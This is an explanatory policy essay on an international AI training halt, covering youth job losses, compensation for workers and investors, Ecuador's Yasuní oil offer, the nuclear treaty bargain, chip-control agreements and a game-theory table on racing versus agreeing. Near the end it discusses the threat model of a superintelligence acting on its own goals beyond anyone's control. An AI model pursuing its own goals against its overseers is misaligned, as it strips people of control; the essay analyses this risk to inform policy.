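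In a summary of their paper *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the others. The resulting gap is 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The fall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they are dismissing more. News reports could easily give the mistaken impression that 19% of these young workers had lost their jobs.

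Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates rather than AI when the first version of the study appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The losses are also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause.

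SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, but Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings could be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. According to Brookings, several of the main studies compare employment trends with each occupation's exposure to AI, a method that can show a correlation but cannot easily establish its cause.

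AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though the size of the effect is uncertain. This harm is much smaller than mass unemployment, but it could grow quickly, because today's models are far more capable than those most employers had begun to use when the effect first appeared.

A halt could limit further job losses among these young workers, but it would not restore the jobs already lost, because employers would keep using existing models and more firms would adopt them. To restore those jobs, governments would have to restrict how employers use AI, which few supporters of a halt propose.

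Early-retirement payments like Germany's would also help the wrong people, since AI seems to be harming people at the start of their careers. Wage insurance makes up the difference from an earlier wage, so it wouldn't help someone who has never been hired. Subsidies for employers who hire young people, or paid apprenticeships, would work better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find employment rising among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice, and apprenticeships would give young people more of that knowledge.

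### Support that depends on more AI

Politicians and AI companies have proposed ways to help workers whom AI displaces. These proposals mostly assume that AI will keep growing.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and benefits that would expand automatically when AI displaced enough workers. Under a halt, the fund would probably grow more slowly, because AI companies would be worth less. An electrician who lost her job because a treaty had stopped work on a building site would not get the extra benefits, since AI had not displaced her.

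Anthropic published its own list of ideas in October 2025, including grants for training workers and, if the disruption became more serious, taxes on the tokens that models produce. A token tax could still raise revenue during a halt on training, because people would keep using existing models, and governments could use that revenue to pay for the transition. But Anthropic proposed the tax to share the gains of a growing industry, and it would raise less if the industry stopped growing.

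The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt data-centre construction, but it promises support only to workers displaced by AI, not to the builders it would put out of work.

A government could avoid choosing between the two groups by supporting workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. General wage insurance would cover both an electrician who lost her job because of a halt and a translator replaced by AI, without requiring either to prove the cause. Such proof would often be impossible, as the dispute over the 19% gap suggests. The insurance would cost more than a scheme for one industry, but it would be ready before anyone knew whether AI was going to speed up or stop.

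### Whether AI investors deserve compensation

Investors have a reasonable case for payment. They built data centres legally, often with tax breaks and official encouragement, and it seems unfair to invite a company to build something and then forbid its use. If governments could do this without paying, investors would also demand higher returns before building other useful things a future government might dislike, such as nuclear plants. Compensation might also make a treaty possible, because owners with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would fight a halt that ruined them, and the delay could harm the public much more than the payment would.

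The argument against compensating investors is that they knew the risks. Leaders of the largest AI companies have warned for years that their technology could be catastrophic, and in 2026 some of them called for a slower pace. Investors in such an industry should expect governments to restrict it eventually, and share prices should already reflect that. Compensation would then pay investors for a risk they accepted in the hope of large profits. The money would come from taxpayers, many of whom are poorer than the shareholders and never agreed to the risk.

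Compensation could also encourage the building that a treaty is supposed to prevent. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance of a halt that would make its proposed $10 billion data centre worthless. The expected loss of $2 billion might be enough to stop the project. If the government promises to repay the full cost, the company can ignore the risk and build.

The investors' best reply is that knowing a technology is dangerous doesn't mean knowing that a government will ban it. The warnings about AI were public, but no major government had limited training in response, and the US president promised not to. Germany paid coal companies even though they had known about climate change for decades.

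The German payments are weak support for this argument, however, because Germany paid partly to avoid lawsuits and to keep an agreement together. Those are good practical reasons to pay, but they do not show that Germany owed the money. For similar practical reasons, governments should probably pay AI investors something to get a treaty, but they should try to pay as little as will work.

Governments could compensate owners of AI equipment only for money already spent, not for expected profits. They would announce a cut-off date early and pay nothing for equipment ordered after it, which would remove the incentive to build in a hurry. They would also subtract whatever the equipment could still earn. If a company had spent $10 billion on a data centre two years earlier and was writing it off over five years, $6 billion would remain. If the site could still earn $4 billion by running existing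 models, the owner would receive $2 billion.

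## What states would receive for holding back

Governments expect to gain from advanced AI and would want something for giving it up, so paying companies and workers would not be enough to secure an AI agreement. Ecuador, for example, offered to leave oil in the ground if other countries paid for part of the lost revenue. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament.

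### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil alone

In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. He asked other countries for a reported $3.6 billion, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The government estimated that this would keep roughly 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, at about $9 a tonne. The money would go into a trust fund managed by the United Nations, and donors could claim it back if Ecuador drilled.

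By August 2013 only about $13 million, or 0.4% of the total, had arrived, and donors had promised roughly $100 million more. Correa abandoned the plan. The National Assembly then declared drilling there to be in the national interest, which overrode the ban on extraction in national parks, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The state spent about $2 billion on the oilfield, Block 43, and production began in 2016.

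Campaigners fought legal battles for a decade to get a referendum on the oil block. In August 2023, 58.9% of voters chose to close it, this time without payment from abroad. ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026) reports that the block was then producing about 55,000 barrels a day and earning the state around $1.2 billion a year. Donors had paid in $13 million, equal to about four days of that income.

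Ecuador's Constitutional Court gave the government until 31 August 2024 to shut every well (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The government thought closing them within a year would be unsafe and has postponed closure until 2029, saying that closing them immediately would harm the economy. The state oil company closed 10 of 246 wells in 2024 and planned to close another 48 in 2025, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025), though the government's count for 2024 is five. By March 2026, only a handful had been closed. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had also ordered Ecuador to stop drilling because it threatens Indigenous groups living nearby in voluntary isolation.

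The block was still producing close to 40,000 barrels a day in June 2026 (Richani, *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*, 2026). That is 27% less than at the time of the vote, but natural decline could account for much of the difference. Waorani people, whose ancestral land includes the block, marched on the third anniversary of the vote to demand that the government carry it out (Amazon Watch, *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows*, 2026).

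If the state's income has fallen in line with production, five more years of pumping will bring in about $4.4 billion, more than Correa asked the world to pay. The vote and two court rulings legally required the government to close the block but provided nothing to replace the money.

### Paying for clean energy instead of lost revenue

Newell and Simms take Yasuní as a warning. They accept research showing that the world would gain more from the avoided damage than it would spend on compensating producers, but they doubt whether anyone would pay. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a donor country $9 and prevents $50 of damage worldwide, 4% of which the donor would have suffered. The donor would get $2 of benefit for its $9, so it would rather let someone else pay, even though all countries together would come out ahead.

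Potential donors also feared that other oil producers would ask for the same deal. A government could demand payment for oil it would never have drilled, and donors would find it hard to tell. Newell and Simms say there is a fine line between compensation and what other countries see as extortion. Their Global Transition Fund would therefore pay for clean energy where people need it, regardless of how much oil a country owns.

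Ecuador had also meant to spend much of the Yasuní money on renewable energy, so the two plans differ mainly in how they set the amount a country receives. Under Correa's plan, a country with more oil could ask for more money, whereas Newell and Simms's plan could give a poor country with no oil more than a richer one with a great deal. Newell and Simms's plan therefore removes the reward for threatening to drill, and it lets donors see what their money has paid for.

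But a clean-energy fund doesn't solve Ecuador's problem. Solar panels can replace the electricity from burning oil, but not the money a government earns by exporting it. According to Human Rights Watch, Ecuador depends on fossil fuels for about 12% of its economy. The fund would help an oil importer more than an exporter, and exporters are the countries that have to close wells.

Newell and Simms do not discuss AI, but their objection to compensation would apply even more strongly to it. Nobody can measure a government's intention to train a frontier model the way geologists can measure an oil reserve, so a country could announce a national AI project that it never meant to finish and ask for money to cancel it. An AI agreement would do better to offer things that states can use instead of compensation, as the nuclear treaty tried to do.

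### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, and all other members accept international inspections.

The states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise not to build them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The treaty probably helped, although American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own weapons.

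The record on civil technology is mixed. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. But supplier countries are reluctant to share uranium enrichment technology, because it can also produce material for a bomb. In 2008 they also agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had built nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This made membership a little less valuable, because India got much of the reward without joining.

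Disarmament has the worst record. The world's arsenals kept growing for almost two decades after the treaty opened for signature, peaking at about 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms, counted an estimated 12,187 at the start of this year in *World nuclear forces* (2026). The fall of more than 80% is probably mostly due to the end of the Cold War and direct deals between Washington and Moscow. SIPRI (2026) also reports that all nine nuclear states were modernising their arsenals in 2025. New START, which limited American and Russian weapons, has expired.

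Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years. The latest conference, held over four weeks in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites. Many other members thought that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

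Even an agreed document would have achieved little disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers, despite many other disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was missing from the final version, including calls for a successor to New START and for a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames both the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

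Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons made a firmer promise than states with them. They agreed not to build the weapons, and in return the nuclear states agreed to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. Building a bomb plainly breaks the treaty, but nobody can say when slow negotiation does. If an AI agreement let some countries keep more powerful models for now, it should set a date for them to come down to the common limit.

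### Who has to give something up first

The nuclear treaty was easier for powerful states to accept because they could keep their weapons. Newell and Simms borrow its structure but would have the OECD countries and Russia close their mines and fields first. This is fairer, because those countries have gained most from fossil fuels and can best afford to stop. But it also requires the biggest sacrifice from the states most able to refuse.

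An AI agreement could follow either approach. The leading countries could keep their best models while everyone else promised not to build any, which would suit the United States and China but give other countries little reason to join. Or the leaders could stop first. MIRI's draft falls between the two, letting every country keep existing models, which favours the leaders, but applying the same limits on new training to the United States and China as to everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

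### Chips in return for controls

The AI proposal closest to the nuclear treaty's bargain is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency would set standards for how governments regulate frontier training and check whether governments met them. Only countries that met the standards could import the most advanced AI chips in large quantities. A country that failed could start buying again once it met them. The nuclear treaty similarly forbids members to export nuclear material to states that don't accept inspections of it.

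Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments could start the scheme. Those governments would also have a commercial reason to join, because if they regulated their own AI companies, they would not want chips sold to a country that attracted business by having no rules.

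It would also be hard for a country to take the reward and then leave the agreement. New chips overtake old ones so quickly that a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive, so it has to remain in good standing to keep buying. This is an advantage over a single payment like the one Ecuador wanted.

However, it depends on progress continuing. Belfield designed the agreement for a world in which regulated companies keep training frontier models. Under a halt, old chips would stay useful for longer, so the threat of cutting off supplies would be weaker. The chips would also be worth less to buyers, who could run existing models on them but could no longer train frontier models.

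Belfield acknowledges several drawbacks. Controls encourage smuggling, training methods that need less computing power, and new chip industries outside the agreement. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but did not have strong AI regulation when he wrote in 2024, might resent having to qualify. China might see the scheme as hostile, and he expects the agency to begin without it. He replies that American export controls already keep advanced chips from China, and that his plan would at least give it a way to earn access. That reply is fair but incomplete, because China would have to let an agency led by its rival's allies judge its regulation.

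### What MIRI's draft offers members

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, or because the United States and China want them to. They also mention two other benefits, security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these were not enough, they propose economic sanctions.

Under the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, only members could own or operate large numbers of AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, and the agency would only track the sales. Each sale of chipmaking machines would need approval, based on the risk that the buyer would divert them or leave the treaty. A member could therefore buy chips but might never be able to make its own. Nuclear suppliers similarly prefer to sell reactors and keep enrichment to themselves.

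The draft would not give members access to models they had not trained, including the best existing ones, unless the owners agreed. Members would have to help fund the agency, while contributions to help poorer countries use safe AI would be voluntary. This is a meagre version of the third pillar, especially since the November draft would let countries outside the agreement rent monitored chips in member countries.

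A better offer would be fairly cheap. The Abilene campus in Texas has the power for roughly 440,000 chips of the H100's class, and 5% of those would be 22,000. Suppose a member country used them to run a model with 700 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP. If each chip managed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then

22,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 × 10¹¹ tokens a day.

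In a country of 100 million people, that is about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, per person each day. So the leading countries could give many others a generous supply of today's AI without giving up much of their own computing power.

Recipients would still worry that a foreign government could cut them off. Any country whose hospitals or ministries relied on American AI would have noticed the US order that led to Fable 5's suspension. Recipients would probably want the chips on their own territory, with inspectors present, and their own copies of the model weights. This would make the offer more valuable but also spread copies of the weights, so it would suit only models that governments accept they can never recall.

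The promise of security also needs work. It is mainly a promise that nobody else will build superintelligence, which is valuable to anyone who shares MIRI's fear. But the September draft would also let members use cyberattacks or military force, as a last resort, to stop any country, including another member, from developing superintelligence. The council would judge the action only afterwards. Countries that watched the attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites might doubt that inspections would protect them. The draft would be more attractive if it barred attacks on any member that inspectors had cleared, unless the council had first voted to allow them.

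A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. This would make it harder to join for the benefits and then leave with them, as North Korea did with the nuclear treaty.

| Agreement | What most members give up | What they receive | What the leading states do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Nuclear weapons | Civil nuclear technology | Keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament |
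| Fossil fuel treaty | New fields, then existing ones | Money and technology for clean energy | Close their own fields first |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Unregulated frontier training | Advanced chips | Regulate their own developers and control exports |
| MIRI's drafts | Large training runs and some research | AI chips under monitoring | Accept the same limits but keep existing models |

### What could replace frontier AI

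Solar power can replace coal, but frontier AI is harder to replace because people hope it will bring several things, including new medicines, faster economic growth and military power.

#### Specialised systems

A specialised system does one kind of task, such as driving a car or reading a scan. Scher and colleagues want to exempt such systems because they can be very useful without getting closer to superintelligence. The best example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its creators win a Nobel Prize. It probably took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a third of the amount at which MIRI's draft would start to require approval. Some of the scientific progress people hope to get from frontier AI could therefore continue under a strict halt.

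But AlphaFold worked partly because biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes and publishing the results. Many problems have no comparable data, and each new system needs its own experts. A general model is attractive because it might work on problems for which nobody has built a special tool. Some specialised systems are also dangerous, such as one that designs viruses, so the exemption could not cover all of them.

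#### Existing models

Today's models already write software, translate and answer questions, and most organisations are still learning how to use them. Companies took decades to rearrange their factories around electric motors, and much of the gain came after the motors were good enough. If AI is similar, existing models would still bring years of growth after a halt. Their faults would also be more familiar to users than those of new models.

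This is probably the best substitute for ordinary users and for countries far behind the frontier. It is much less attractive to anyone who wants AI to do things existing models can't, such as run a long research project without help. It also gives no country an advantage over others, because many good models have public weights and rivals have their own.

#### Slower development under supervision

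Under the last option, governments would get frontier AI later. MIRI's conditions for ending its proposed halt include a global project that develops AI cautiously under international monitoring. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, with companies as partners. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to rival firms.

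Delaying advanced AI would mean losing some of its benefits. Suppose it would raise economic growth from 2% to 3% a year. If it arrived ten years late, the economy would be about 9% smaller in every later year than it would have been without the delay. People who died waiting for a medicine would lose far more. A government might accept these losses to avoid a catastrophe, but a halt of several decades would offer today's voters very little.

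Supervised development also leaves open who controls the result. If the project belonged to the United States and its allies, China would be giving up its own programme to help its rival win. Joint control would avoid this, but neither side would gain an advantage over the other.

### A lead cannot be shared

None of these substitutes gives a country a military or economic lead, and nothing that every country received could do so. Solar power still benefits each country when all of them have it, but an AI model gives no country a lead if the others have equally good ones.

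Only an assurance that its rival won't have a lead either can compensate a state for forgoing one, which is how arms control works between equals. The United States would give up the chance to overtake China's armed forces, and China would give up the same chance in return. Neither needs money, but each needs to be able to check what the other is doing. For the two leading powers, inspections would therefore fill much of the role that clean energy fills in the fossil fuel treaty.

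The exchange is less even if one side is ahead, because the leader gives up a lead it already has for a promise from a follower that may never get one. A common cap on training would also let the follower catch up to the cap. Amodei estimates that America leads China by six to twelve months. Losing that lead would matter a great deal if AI soon began to improve itself so quickly that no one could catch a country six months ahead. An American government that believed this would want much more than inspections in return.

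#### When nobody can control the lead

The best answer to such a government is that a lead in AI is worth nothing if nobody can control the AI. A nuclear bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, so its owner can deter others with it. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence would act on its own goals, and that no one yet knows how to give it the right ones. If they are right, the country that built one first would be destroyed along with its rivals.

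A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let w be a country's chance of winning the race, and r the chance that the winner cannot control what it builds. Suppose that winning with a controllable system is worth 1 to the country and that losing to one costs it 1. An uncontrolled system costs it L, whoever built it. Then

value of racing = (1 − r) × (2w − 1) − r × L.

If every country keeps the agreement, their positions don't change, which counts as a payoff of zero. The agreement is better than racing if L is greater than (1 − r) × (2w − 1) ÷ r. The table shows this threshold, which is how many times worse than losing the race an uncontrolled system would have to be.

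| Chance of winning | Risk of losing control 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 20 | 200 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 50 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 7.2 | 79 | 799 |

If two countries are equally likely to win, racing gains them nothing on average, and any risk of catastrophe makes an agreement better. A country that is 90% sure of winning needs more persuading. But at the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, it should still prefer an agreement if extinction is more than about seven times as bad as losing to a rival, which most people would surely think it is. If its government puts the risk at 0.1%, extinction has to be about 800 times as bad for an agreement to be better, and some officials might then prefer to race.

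An agreement can make sense even if a lead in AI has some value, but whether it does depends heavily on how likely governments think a loss of control is. Each government is also likely to judge itself kindly, and may believe that its own developers are careful and that the danger comes from the other side's.

A more practical objection is that a lead in AI becomes useful before the AI becomes uncontrollable. A model that finds weaknesses in a rival's computer systems could give a country a real advantage long before anyone built a superintelligence. At each step, a government might believe that the next model is still safe enough and want to stop just after its rival does. MIRI answers that nobody can tell in advance which step is the dangerous one, so countries should stop well before it. This is right if the danger is as great as MIRI thinks, but it means giving up some leads that governments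 could have controlled, and only a matching sacrifice by the other side can make up for that loss.

The argument also gives no country a reason to stop alone. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If a rival will build an uncontrollable system anyway, a country that stops gives up its chance of winning and still faces most of the danger. A government that accepts everything MIRI says about superintelligence could therefore keep racing until it was confident that the others would stop too.
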